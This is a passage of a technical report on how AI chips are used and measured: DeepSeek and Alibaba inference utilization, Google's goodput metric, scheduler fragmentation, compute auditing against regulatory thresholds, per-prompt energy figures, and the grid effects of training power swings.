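The calculated total of 226.9 nodes almost exactly matches the 226.75 DeepSeek reported. The published speeds must therefore be averages over all time in service, including any time nodes spent waiting.

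All these percentages are too low, because the formula leaves out the compute used for attention. DeepSeek's model had to relate each output token to an average of 4,989 earlier tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, at a similar text length, attention added only 6% to 9% to the formula's result. But DeepSeek's model uses about an eleventh as many parameters per token, so attention probably makes up a much larger share of its compute.

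The estimate also cannot distinguish idle time from slow processing. Nodes that ran all day at 21% of peak would produce as many tokens as nodes that ran half the day at 42%.

A test by other engineers gives a rough idea of how long DeepSeek's nodes waited. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running DeepSeek's model on 12 nodes of H100s with prompts of 2,000 tokens. Each node generated 22,300 output tokens a second, and DeepSeek's average per node was a third lower. All else being equal, DeepSeek's decoding nodes would have spent a third of their time waiting. But the H100 exchanges data with other chips faster than the H800, DeepSeek's users had longer texts, and a test can supply requests without a break, so the nodes probably waited less than that.

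### Memory speed limits decoding

Decoding reached less than half of prefill's share of peak. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, describes prefill as limited by computing speed and decoding as limited by bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. A shortage of users is not the main reason for the gap.

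In prefill, the chip processes many prompt tokens together, so it uses each parameter it reads from memory in many calculations. In decoding, it generates one token of an answer per step and has to read the parameters again each time. If it served only one user, it would spend nearly all its time reading. Operators therefore generate many users' answers in a batch, so that the chip reads the parameters once per step for all of them.

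DeepSeek's design needs especially large batches. Each layer of the model contains 256 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them, so an average expert processes one token in 32. To give every expert enough tokens, DeepSeek spread the model over 18 nodes for decoding, so that 144 chips shared one large batch and each chip held only a few experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that throughput per node rises as more nodes share the work.

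The size of these batches follows from DeepSeek's figures. The service produced an average of 1.94 million output tokens a second, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so about 93,000 answers were in progress at any moment, or 88 per decoding chip. A group of 144 chips worked on about 12,700 answers at once, which gave each expert about 400 tokens per step.

Adding more users to a batch would make fuller use of the arithmetic units, but every answer in progress needs memory for its own intermediate results (the KV cache), and larger batches slow down each answer. A decoding chip running at 14% of peak may therefore have little room for more users at the promised speed.

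### Reserve for sudden demand

Demand changes slowly enough over a day that a company can move whole nodes between jobs, as DeepSeek did. But demand also jumps within seconds, too fast for this method. According to Gao and colleagues, loading a model onto a chip and starting the software takes tens of seconds. Providers of interactive services usually promise to start an answer sooner than that, so they have to keep chips ready for sudden demand.

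Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 24-hour record of requests from Microsoft. The busiest minute had 1.7 times the day's average number of requests, so a service with just enough chips for that minute would use 59% of its capacity on average over the day. Shorter bursts can be much steeper. In one five-minute window, the busiest second had 4.22 times the window's average, though in two other windows it had only 1.58 and 1.73 times. An operator doesn't need enough chips for every such second, because some requests can queue briefly, but it needs more spare chips if the acceptable wait is shorter.

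They also replayed a day of production requests from a different record on eight H800s running Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. On average, 18.9% of the chips' processing units were active and 14.3% of their memory was in use. Both shares would have been roughly twice as high if four chips had handled the same traffic. The test therefore shows how uneven traffic leaves chips unused, but it doesn't measure how much spare capacity any company has.

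### Rarely used models at Alibaba

A company that offers many models has another reason to keep chips idle. A model can answer only while its parameters are in a chip's memory, so even a rarely used model takes up at least one chip, or several if it is large.

*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on Alibaba Cloud Model Studio, a platform that offers customers many models. In a sample of 167.6 million requests to 779 models on about 30,000 GPUs, 94% of the models received only 1.35% of the requests (about 2.3 million) but occupied 17.7% of the GPUs (about 5,300). On average, each of these GPUs handled about a sixteenth as many requests as a GPU that served popular models. At the popular models' rate, fewer than 350 GPUs would have been enough, assuming the requests were similar.

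Popular models had idle chips too. Xiang and colleagues show that requests for a large model on a cluster of more than 2,000 GPUs sometimes exceeded the capacity Alibaba had reserved for it. Reserving more would have covered the bursts but left more chips idle between them.

An obvious remedy is to put several models on one chip. But the models on the platform take up 25 gigabytes on average, so a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory holds only two or three. Another method is to load a model when a request arrives and remove it once the answer is complete. Xiang and colleagues calculate how many models would then have to be loaded at any moment. If each of M models receives λ requests a second at random times, and an answer takes T seconds, the average number of active models is:

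active models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

The term e^(−λT) is the probability that a given model has no answer in progress. On Alibaba's platform, a rarely used model received 0.037 requests a second, or one every 27 seconds, and an answer took about 17 seconds. On average, between 46 and 47 of every 100 such models are therefore answering a request at any moment. All 100 together receive 3.7 requests a second, which one or two chips could handle if the requests were all for the same model. But loading each model onto its own chip for the length of an answer would occupy about 47 chips.

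### Switching models between tokens

Aegaeon, the system that Xiang and colleagues built, can switch a chip from one model to another in the middle of an answer. Alibaba's target is to deliver the first token within ten seconds and each further token within a tenth of a second. A chip can generate tokens faster than that, so it can store the extra tokens from one model and run another model while the first user is still receiving the stored text.

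To switch models, the chip moves the KV cache of the unfinished answers to the server's main memory, removes the old model, loads the new one and brings back that model's KV cache. A simple implementation takes tens of seconds. Aegaeon shortens this by keeping copies of models in main memory, loading the next model early and reusing parts of the software that don't change. About half the switches were almost instant, and the others took less than a second.

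In a test on 16 H800s, with six chips handling prefill and ten handling decoding, Aegaeon served up to 70 models, seven per decoding chip, and delivered at least 90% of the tokens on time. But when the time limits were cut to a fifth (two seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one), it no longer did better than an earlier system that keeps at most two models on each chip and doesn't switch between them.

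Alibaba then used Aegaeon for 47 of the models on its platform, which cut the number of GPUs they needed by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. The GPUs were H20s, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Their utilization averaged 48.1% over 70 hours, compared with 13.3% on the least busy group of chips and 33.9% on the busiest before the change. The researchers saw no missed service targets in those 70 hours.

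Packing more models onto each chip probably explains only part of this saving. Of the 47 models, 28 ran on one chip each and 19 needed four each, so one copy of every model needs 104 chips. Alibaba had been using more than eleven times that number, and afterwards it still had about twice that number. Xiang and colleagues explain that production systems keep extra chips for peaks in demand and failures. Much of the saving may therefore have come from sharing one reserve among many models that rarely peak together.

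The 82% saving also applies to a small part of the platform. The 979 chips freed are about 3% of the 30,000 in the earlier sample. Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced that the core technologies were already in use in Model Studio, but did not imply a similar saving on every model there.

### Rollouts on spare inference chips

Idle inference chips can also help train models by generating rollouts for reinforcement learning. A single rollout for an AI agent can involve many turns of acting and reading the result. In tests by Gao and colleagues with two Qwen3 models on 16 H800s, rollouts took over 70% of training time.

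The number of chips that rollouts need changes both within and between training steps. Three quarters of the rollouts finished within 30% of the time the slowest took, which left many chips idle until the last ones ended. The model learns from differences in score between attempts at the same task, so if all attempts succeed or all fail, developers often discard them and generate more. In one test, this raised the number of rollouts in a step to as much as 5.7 times the planned batch. A fixed group of chips will therefore be too small in some steps and partly idle in others.

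ROSE borrows capacity from the chips that serve users. After each training update, it sends them the new parameters, which can be slow if the chips are in another data centre. Sending a full model took up to 145 seconds even at 400 gigabits a second. Because a single update changes fewer than 5% of the parameters, ROSE sends only the changes, which takes less than 20 seconds at 20 gigabits a second.

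The serving chips then hold two models in memory, the one for users and the one in training. When the dedicated rollout chips are full, a scheduler sends extra rollouts to the serving chips. User requests have priority, so during a burst of them ROSE takes memory and computing time away from the rollouts. A delay of a few seconds does little harm to a rollout, but a user would notice it. Finished rollouts go back to the training chips, which use them for the next update.

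Gao and colleagues tested ROSE with up to 48 training chips and 64 serving chips. Training was 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on systems with a fixed set of chips, and the user-facing service stayed within its response-time limits. The test shows that the method works at that size, but not that Alibaba trains models on the chips behind its public services. DeepSeek's night-time handover is better evidence of actual practice, although DeepSeek doesn't specify how much of the work on the released nodes was rollouts.

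In a month, such a handover could add 4% to 5% to the compute used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek released an average of 51 nodes over its 24 hours. If they had all generated rollouts with V3 at the service's normal decoding speed, they would have produced about 65 billion tokens a day. That is 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP by the same formula as before, or 1.5 × 10^23 in a month. Pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the short formula.

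The share is small partly because decoding performs few operations per chip-hour. A developer can therefore spend a large part of its chip time on rollouts and add relatively little to its FLOP total, even where the law counts rollouts as training compute. An inspector who checked only the chips a developer labelled as its training cluster would miss the rollouts on its serving chips.

### The claim that companies use only 5% of their GPUs

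Press reports cite much lower utilization figures than DeepSeek's. The best known comes from Cast AI (2026), which sells software for reducing cloud costs. It found that GPU utilization averaged 5% across the clusters it analysed. Its whole sample consists of tens of thousands of clusters rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all managed with Kubernetes, a common program for distributing software over many servers. TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* gives the number of clusters as 23,000. The GPU data run until April 2026.

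Cast AI measured these figures directly rather than by survey, but only among its own customers, before they turned on its automation features. Those customers may have come to Cast AI because they were wasting money. Cast AI also profits if readers conclude that waste is widespread and that automation fixes it. In *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization* (Gil, 2026), the company's president contrasts the 5% with a cluster of 136 H200s that sustained 49%, and attributes the gap almost entirely to technique. But according to the report's description of its methods, that cluster reached 49% without Cast AI's automation, and the gap may just reflect steadier work.

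The report also uses "utilization" in more than one sense. In a passage on sharing GPUs between programs, it describes utilization rising from around 100% to between 200% and 300%. No chip can be active more than 100% of the time or exceed its peak speed, so this figure must measure something else, perhaps the amount of GPU capacity the programs requested for each physical GPU. Cast AI nevertheless concludes from the 5% figure that organisations have about 20 times the GPU capacity they use. That would follow only if 100% were attainable, but well-run training jobs reach an MFU of 35% to 45%.

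Cast AI doesn't make clear whether its average weights every GPU equally or every cluster equally. Suppose 99 clusters have one GPU each at 4.5% utilization, and one cluster has 136 GPUs at 49%. The average over clusters is about 5%, but the average over GPUs is about 30%.

Some of the causes Cast AI lists also apply at Alibaba, such as giving each model its own GPU when requests arrive irregularly. Cast AI also says that companies hold on to GPUs they don't need because they might not get them back if they gave them up. Amazon raised the price of reserved H200s by 15% in January 2026, and a shortage makes such hoarding more attractive.

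News reports overstated the finding. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* described it as low utilization for "most AI GPUs" and attributed the better clusters' results to automation. VentureBeat's *5% GPU utilization* called the waste a $401 billion problem.

VentureBeat's *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered* reports that 86% of enterprises in VentureBeat's own survey said their GPUs ran at half capacity or less, a range that includes both 5% and 45%. The June survey covered 573 technical leaders at companies with at least 100 employees. VentureBeat divided it into five parallel surveys, so the GPU question may have reached only a fraction of the 573. The respondents were also estimating GPU use, which many of their companies may not measure well. VentureBeat's *The AI compute gap* describes enterprises buying infrastructure faster than they can account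 for what they already have.

Neither source represents a frontier developer. A company that rents GPUs for a few models with irregular traffic is much like the least-used part of Alibaba's platform. DeepSeek had about 93,000 answers in progress at once, which smooths out the demand from individual users, and it had research and training to run on the chips that its users didn't need at night.

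## Google's chip fleet: separating waiting, lost work and slow programs

A company that trains models and serves users on the same chips, as DeepSeek does, needs to know where its capacity goes. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's method for measuring this and applies it to the TPUs (tensor processing units, Google-designed chips) that run Google's internal work. The measure, ML Productivity Goodput (MPG), is the product of three shares, which engineers can use to trace a low result to the scheduler, the supporting software or the program itself.

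### Three shares and their product

| Share | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling goodput | Chip-time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once | All chip-time in the fleet |
| Runtime goodput | Chip-time spent on progress that a checkpoint has saved | Chip-time in which a job has all its chips |
| Program goodput | Time the program's arithmetic would take at peak speed | Time the program actually took |

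Scheduling goodput is stricter than occupancy, the share of chips assigned to any job. If a job needs 1,000 chips and holds 990 while waiting for the other ten, occupancy counts 990 chips and scheduling goodput counts none. Runtime goodput falls when chips wait for data or for a program to load, and when a failure or an eviction wipes out unsaved work.

Program goodput resembles MFU. Google estimates the ideal time from the operations in the original program, before the compiler translates it into instructions for the chip. Recomputation that the compiler adds therefore lowers the score, as it does with MFU.

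Each denominator is essentially the numerator of the share before it, so most of the terms cancel:

MPG = scheduling × runtime × program goodput = chip-time needed at peak speed / all chip-time in the fleet

An invented fleet of 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. Jobs have all their chips for 60% of that time, or 144,000 chip-hours. Of those, 90%, or 129,600, go into progress that is kept. The programs run at half of peak speed, so the fleet does the work of 64,800 chip-hours at peak speed, and its MPG is 27%. Another fleet of the same size can have the same MPG for a different reason.

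| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling goodput | 60% | 90% |
| Runtime goodput | 90% | 90% |
| Program goodput | 50% | 33% |
| MPG | 27% | 27% |
| Chip-hours a day without a complete job | 96,000 | 24,000 |
| Chip-hours a day of surviving work | 129,600 | 194,400 |

Fleet A's owner should work on the scheduler. Fleet B's programs are slow, so its chips spend 50% more time on the same amount of required arithmetic.

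Improving one share can lower another. Suppose a job computes for 100 hours and spends ten more on loading and restarting, so its runtime goodput is 91%. If engineers double the program's speed, the computing takes 50 hours but the overhead still takes ten. The job now finishes in 60 hours instead of 110, but its runtime goodput falls to 83%. Wongpanich and colleagues list this effect and a similar one in which faster programs reduce scheduling goodput. A developer that published only one of the three shares could therefore look worse after an improvement.

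### What Google measured and what it withheld

Scheduling goodput was above 95% for jobs of every size, and highest for the smallest and largest. Wongpanich and colleagues think very large jobs do well because the scheduler avoids evicting them, since restarting them takes a lot of resources, and very small ones do well because they finish quickly and fit almost anywhere. When the scheduler needs room, it tends to evict medium-sized jobs.

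The figures by size, including the 95%, probably compare the time a job had all its chips with the time it held or wanted them, which would leave out chips that nobody had requested. The definition requires dividing by the whole fleet, but the shares for the different sizes would then add up to far more than 100%, so the 95% can't be the share of Google's chips that had a job.

Training had a higher runtime goodput than serving, where demand varies with the users. The definition of runtime goodput also suits training better, because serving produces no checkpoints, and Wongpanich and colleagues don't define it separately for serving. Runtime goodput varied most for bulk inference, which processes large batches of data with no user waiting. It dropped for several months as Google moved from models that fit on one chip to larger models, which were split across many chips and had parameters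 that took longer to read.

The firmest numbers are for program goodput. Many of the Google programs that use the most compute spent much of their time exchanging data between chips. Google's engineers split these exchanges and the calculations that depended on them into smaller pieces, so that chips could calculate while data was still arriving. This raised throughput to up to 1.38 times its previous level, and a language model with 500 billion parameters reached 72% of peak speed on 1,024 TPUs. That is far above the usual range for MFU, but it is a showcase result for one model and weak evidence about the average program. Google also tracks the 150 workloads that use the most compute as a fixed benchmark, to see whether a compiler change written for one program helps others too.

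Program goodput is low on new chips because engineers haven't yet adapted the software to them. It rises as engineers adapt the software, then falls again as Google retires the chip. A developer's operations per chip can therefore stay low well after it buys the chips.

Wongpanich and colleagues do not give an MPG for the whole fleet, and describe its size only as thousands of accelerators. They withhold measured details of capacity, occupancy and duty cycle (Google's term for the busy share), citing proprietary reasons. One chart of runtime goodput shows only changes relative to a baseline, for workloads labelled Segment A, B and C. Two others, on training versus inference and on the life of a chip, are "notional" examples that illustrate patterns but do not establish actual values.

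Smaller developers have published absolute figures, though under different definitions. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a goodput of 81.3% for a 69-hour stage of training after pretraining and 86.1% for a later 24.8-hour stage. The denominator is the run's whole duration, including time spent rescheduling the job. Google would count some of that time against scheduling goodput.

### Why large jobs strand chips

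If 100 servers have eight chips each and every server is running one job on a single chip, 700 of the 800 chips are idle, but a job that needs a complete server can't start. Large training jobs are especially hard to place because they need all their chips at the same time, an arrangement called gang scheduling. At Google, the chips must also form the right physical shape. Wongpanich and colleagues note that a job needing thousands of chips in a particular mesh may never start if the free chips are scattered across clusters.

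*COMPASS-ABS* (2026) simulates the problem with records from real clusters. Six existing scheduling methods kept large jobs waiting throughout one 90-minute window, even though there were almost always more idle GPUs than the next job needed. Over 90% of the waiting jobs needed more than 30 empty eight-GPU servers, and most methods left only 20 to 30 empty. GPU utilisation stayed between 80% and 90%. A method that moved running jobs together reduced the waiting to about ten minutes in total, but it assumes that the operator can move a job within seconds.

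*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses six months of work from 81 Alibaba departments on a shared cluster of 155,410 GPUs. The data leave out the pretraining of the largest models, which usually runs on separate clusters. Some idle GPUs could not be used for certain jobs because they were on partly occupied servers or on servers whose CPUs were already fully booked. For jobs that needed eight GPUs and 128 CPU cores, about 9,000 idle GPUs, or 28% of all idle ones, were unusable.

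Network location further limited which free GPUs a job could use. Each switch at Alibaba connects 256 to 512 GPUs, and GPUs exchange data 27% faster under one switch than across several, so users often ask for GPUs under the same switch. The free H20s could accommodate 15 jobs of 256 GPUs each if the jobs could spread across switches, but only four if each job had to stay under one. That requirement reduces the H20s usable for jobs of this size from 3,840 to 1,024. For A100s, the number of jobs fell from three to none.

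Smaller jobs can fill many of these gaps, but they may then block the next large job. Alibaba therefore sells the leftover capacity at a discount for low-priority jobs, which it can evict. High-priority jobs alone occupied 68% of the GPUs on average, and the two groups together occupied 93%. If these averages cover the whole cluster, low-priority jobs used about 39,000 GPUs that would otherwise have had no work. Alibaba also moves running jobs onto fewer servers to empty the others. In a replay of two months of records, this cut the number of partly occupied servers by 20.2%, even though 40% of the tasks were too critical to move.

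### Evictions in Meta's research clusters

Kokolis and colleagues measured the downside of evicting small jobs in their 2024 study of Meta's two A100 research clusters. More than 90% of the jobs there used less than one server, but together they took up less than 10% of GPU time. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs took up 66% of GPU time on the larger cluster and 52% on the smaller one. *SAKURAONE* (2026) found the same pattern on a newer cluster that a single organisation used to develop language models. Large jobs on that cluster also kept their GPUs much busier than small jobs did.

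Meta's scheduler gave large jobs priority. When one failed, the scheduler restarted it immediately, making room by evicting smaller jobs that had run for at least two hours. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, causing 548 evictions that affected more than 7,000 GPUs. On the larger cluster, such evictions accounted for 16% of the goodput lost to hardware failures, assuming every job saved a checkpoint each hour. Under Google's definitions, the work lost by the evicted jobs would lower their runtime goodput, even though it was another job's hardware that failed.

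Meta reports cluster utilisation of 83% and 85%. These are probably the shares of GPUs assigned to jobs, since 11 months at those rates would come to about 160 million GPU-hours, close to the "over 150 million" that Kokolis and colleagues analysed. They leave out MFU because it is hard to apply to a whole cluster running different programs.

Kokolis and colleagues estimate that the largest high-priority jobs, on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs, spent about 90% of their time productively. The total includes time in the queue, so this is a broader measure than Google's runtime goodput. Meta could not reliably track checkpoint and restart times across its clusters, so the researchers assumed five minutes for each. They also assumed that every job saved checkpoints at the best possible interval. The 90% figure is therefore partly modeled, even though it comes from the clusters' operator.

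### Assigned chips and busy chips

The University of Chicago runs a much smaller shared cluster for research and teaching, and publishes both its usage figures and how it calculates them. The figures come from Slurm, a widely used scheduler that also runs Meta's research clusters. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Utilization* page gives two rates for a one-year period, without stating its end date. Jobs held 77.7% of the available GPU-hours and 73.5% of the installed GPU-hours. The rates differ because repairs and maintenance left 94.6% of the installed hours available. Jobs held 810,100 GPU-hours in total, which implies that GPUs were out of service for about 60,000 GPU-hours and were available but had no job for about 230,000.

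None of these figures measures how busy the GPUs are. According to the institute's *Methodology*, a job that holds eight H100s and uses only one looks the same in Slurm as a job that keeps all eight fully busy. To tell them apart, the institute would need to install software that reads each GPU's counters, which it has not yet done.

When operators read the counters, they often find a wide gap between the computing capacity reserved and the capacity used. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored 319 GPUs at another university and found that in half of the jobs, less than 5% of the GPU's processing units were active on average. *NotebookOS* (2025) examined records of interactive work, in which people write code, run it and think about the result, and found that reserved GPUs were idle more than 81% of the time.

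Production clusters have the same gap between assigned and busy chips. Alibaba had assigned 93% of its GPUs, but Li and colleagues found that the median utilisation of processing units in online inference was only 6%. Most of the online inference work came from recommendation models and other older types of AI. For Alibaba's Qwen language models, the median was 26%. Training had the highest utilisation of any kind of job, so a company whose GPUs mostly train large models would probably have a smaller gap.

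### What an outside auditor could learn

An auditor can calculate an upper limit on compute from even a crude scheduler record, without knowing how busy the chips were, as long as the record includes every chip. Chicago's accounts don't show which of the cluster's five GPU models, from the A40 to the H200, a job used. But even if all 810,100 hours had been on H100s, which have the same peak speed as the H200, the total could not exceed 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 16 bits or 5.8 × 10^24 at 8 bits. No model trained only on this cluster in that period could therefore have reached the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

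For a large developer, the upper limit would be far above any threshold, and the auditor would have to find out what the jobs were. *OmniPilot* (2026) tried something similar with 500,000 Slurm jobs on a university cluster. The records contained utilisation and whether a job had ended normally, but not the AI model, the number precision or the tokens per second. Only 903 jobs appeared to be running vLLM, a common program for serving language models. Users' job scripts might have revealed more, but the researchers did not search them, for privacy reasons.

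Public records contain even less. Chicago never collects job names, which can include grant numbers and the titles of unpublished papers. It also removes job IDs and server names, according to the institute's *Data access* page. An auditor could use the published data to check the institute's arithmetic, but would need the original Slurm records to follow one job from start to finish.

Google's internal records would be much more useful. To calculate program goodput, Google has to estimate the operations each program requires. An auditor could add these up over the steps whose work was kept and get a model's training compute without assuming a utilisation rate. That would require Google to reveal details of the model's design. The MPG alone is less sensitive, but it only gives a total for the fleet. If fleets A and B consisted of H100s, an MPG of 27% would mean 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP of required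 work a day in each, whether for one model or for hundreds.

Under a rule that counted lost work, an auditor would have to separate that work from time spent waiting. Fleet A's runtime goodput of 90% leaves 14,400 chip-hours a day that produced nothing lasting. If the chips spent those hours waiting for data, they performed no extra operations, but if they spent them on work that failures later destroyed, they performed about 11% more operations than the surviving work required. Runtime goodput is 90% in both cases, so the auditor would also need the times of every failure and of the checkpoint before it.

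## Electricity figures: Google's energy per prompt and the power swings of training

Google does not disclose how busy its chips are, but it has published how much electricity it uses to answer a prompt. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, as much as a 100-watt television uses in just under nine seconds. The figure includes the energy used by idle machines kept ready, so it also gives a rare indication of how much spare inference capacity a large developer keeps.

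### What the 0.24 watt-hours include

Google measured power at the power supplies of the machines that served Gemini and split the energy into four parts.

| Part | Watt-hours per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI accelerators | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Facility overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

The host is the ordinary computer that feeds data to the accelerators. PUE captures facility overhead. The calculation leaves out training, data storage, networks outside Google's data centres, and users' devices.

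Many earlier studies measured little more than the accelerators, often in tests that kept them busy. For comparison, Elsworth and colleagues recalculated the Gemini figure in a similar way, counting only active accelerators in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. The result was 0.10 watt-hours, less than half the full figure. Leaving out the host, the idle machines and the overhead accounts for 0.10 watt-hours of the difference, and selecting those data centres accounts for the remaining 0.04.

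Such choices make it hard to compare models or companies. Two tests of Llama 3.1 70B, from the same family as Meta's larger 405B model, found that one prompt used about 0.28 and 1.7 watt-hours. Some tests process one request at a time instead of a batch, which raises the energy per answer. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 watt-hours, but Elsworth and colleagues point out that he did not explain which equipment this covered. His figure was also an average, while Google's is a median.

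### Charging idle machines to prompts

For each model behind the assistant, Google records how long machines are allocated to it and how much of that time they spend idle. It multiplies the idle time by the power an idle machine draws, adds up the results, and divides by all the prompts the model answered in the same period, which is a day or longer:

idle energy per prompt = (idle power × idle hours) / prompts

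Suppose a machine draws 2 kilowatts when active and 0.5 when idle. In one hour it works for 45 minutes, waits for 15, and answers 6,000 prompts. It uses 125 watt-hours while waiting, or about 0.02 watt-hours per prompt. If demand halves and the operator keeps the machine in service, it works for 22.5 minutes and waits for 37.5. It then uses about 313 watt-hours while waiting, spread over 3,000 prompts, or about 0.10 watt-hours each. Idle energy per prompt is five times as high, although each answer takes the same amount of computing.

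Idle machines account for a larger share of time than of energy because they draw less power than active ones. Smolaks reports that idle GPU servers draw 20% of their nameplate power. If Google's machines draw the same percentage when idle and 60% to 80% when active, a 10% idle share of the energy means they were idle for 27% to 33% of their allocated time. This estimate is rough because Google also uses its own TPUs and doesn't publish their idle power.

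The estimate also excludes chips that Google has not allocated to a Gemini model, such as those still in crates or between projects.

Google's energy use per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines, which sit idle less partly because Google moves models between them as demand changes.

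### The median leaves out the expensive prompts

Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model instead of measuring each prompt separately. It ranks the models from lowest to highest average and counts their prompts in that order until it reaches half of the day's total. The average for the model at that point is the day's median. The 0.24 watt-hours and the idle share therefore describe a model in the middle of the ranking.

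A median can be far below the average. If a small model answers 60 of 100 prompts at 0.2 watt-hours each and a large one answers the other 40 at 2 watt-hours each, the median is 0.2 and the average is 0.92. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would therefore miss more than three quarters of the electricity.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. They say the causes include long prompts and answers, and models with low utilisation. But idle capacity uses the most energy per prompt on machines reserved for rarely used models, like those at Alibaba. The median is useful for describing the footprint of a typical question, but it is a poor basis for estimating the total electricity or idle capacity behind the service.

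Outsiders can't check the result, because Google doesn't publish the number of prompts, the names of the models, or the length of the typical prompt and answer. The split into four parts is probably more useful than the total, because it shows how much a measurement of the accelerators alone would leave out.

### Idle power and the limits of PUE

Elsworth and colleagues give an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centres, so cooling and other overhead add 9% to the computing equipment's electricity use. PUE measures how efficiently the building supports that equipment, but the equipment includes idle servers as well as busy ones.

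If all 90,000 chips in the invented fleet were idle, each drawing 0.2 kilowatts, the IT power would be 18 megawatts. With another 3.6 megawatts for cooling and losses, the PUE would be 1.2, the same as when 60,000 chips were working.

PUE can get worse when an operator saves electricity. Suppose the computing equipment at a site draws 50 megawatts and the overhead is 5, for a PUE of 1.10. The operator switches off idle servers that draw 10 megawatts. Some of the fans, pumps and transformers keep drawing the same power, so the overhead falls only to 4.5. The site now draws 44.5 megawatts instead of 55, but its PUE has risen to 1.11.

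*EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training clusters, describes an H100's power dropping by 80% almost instantly when the chip stops calculating and starts exchanging data. For newer chips, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) gives an operating limit of 1,020 watts per GPU in Nvidia's GB200 racks, chosen to match the power budget of each rack. The Lawrence Berkeley laboratory expects GPU servers to average 60% to 80% of their nameplate power between 2024 and 2028, according to Smolaks. A monthly average of 70% doesn't show whether a server calculated steadily at moderate intensity or alternated between full power and waiting.

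### Why training makes power rise and fall

In each step of a large training run, every chip processes its own share of the data and works out how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results so that every copy of the model receives the same update before the next step begins. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by employees of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a GPU draws close to its rated maximum power while it calculates and can fall nearly to idle power while it exchanges data.

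Developers overlap some of the communication with calculation, but most runs still have a phase in which the chips mainly wait for the network. Their power use drops during this phase, and because they all wait at the same time, the drops add up across the site. The drops recur at intervals of about one second to a few tens of seconds, and in extreme cases the power of one data centre swings by tens of megawatts. Power also drops when the chips pause to save a checkpoint, and after a failure, when it stays low until the job restarts.

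*Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E* (Eubanks, 2025), a filing with Missouri's utility regulator, includes a July 2025 white paper by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. The white paper shows how quickly power changed in a 50-megawatt block of a 200-megawatt training centre as a run began, using measurements supplied by a company called EdgeTunePower. At the steepest point, power changed by 1.9 units a second for about a quarter of a second. If one unit is the block's full 50 megawatts, power changed by about 24 megawatts in that time.

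Power use also rose and fell while the training run was active, and the switch between training and saving a checkpoint sometimes took less than a second. NERC had not seen such rapid ramps in inference. Users' requests start and finish at different times, so their effects on power largely cancel out.

These swings matter to the grid because supply has to match demand continuously. According to NVIDIA, generators can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repeated swings can also be dangerous because long power lines, groups of generators and turbine shafts all have natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can cause a growing oscillation.

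Choukse and colleagues found that the power swings of a production training job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Long lines between parts of the grid resonate below one cycle a second and neighbouring generators at roughly one to 2.5, so both overlap with the range of the job's swings. Turbine shafts mostly resonate above that range, at seven cycles a second or more. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations that ended only when its operator disconnected the unit. The disturbance that caused them was about 200 megawatts, and the researchers expect that large training jobs could exceed it.

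Some damage has already occurred inside data centres, Malik reports in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, a Bloomberg article based on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. One unnamed source told Malik that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had cracked, and that batteries now smooth the load there. A former Tesla executive described split-second peaks 50% above a site's design capacity, but his company makes equipment to manage such peaks.

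Grid disturbances can also affect the chips. CIGRE USNC's *NGN Webinar* (2025) lists two events in the territory of Dominion, a Virginia utility, in which several data centres disconnected and demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts per event. Such disturbances could harm a training run more than an ordinary website. NERC's 2025 white paper notes that AI data centres commonly have no backup batteries for their computing equipment and rely on checkpoints instead, so even a brief loss of power can destroy all the work since the last checkpoint.

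### Batteries and dummy calculations

A grid company can limit how fast a site's power may rise or fall, how far it may vary over short periods, and how strongly it may oscillate at dangerous frequencies. Operators can meet these limits by storing energy or by running extra work on chips that would otherwise be idle.

Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each GPU's activity and, when it falls below a set level, multiplies matrices whose results nobody needs. When the training job resumes, Firefly backs off. The chips can stay at up to 100% of their rated power throughout, and training slows by less than 5%. A useful low-priority job could fill the gaps instead, but saving and restoring its state each time would slow both the response to changes in activity and the training. Firefly also shares part of the GPU's software with the training job, so a fault in one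 can crash the other.

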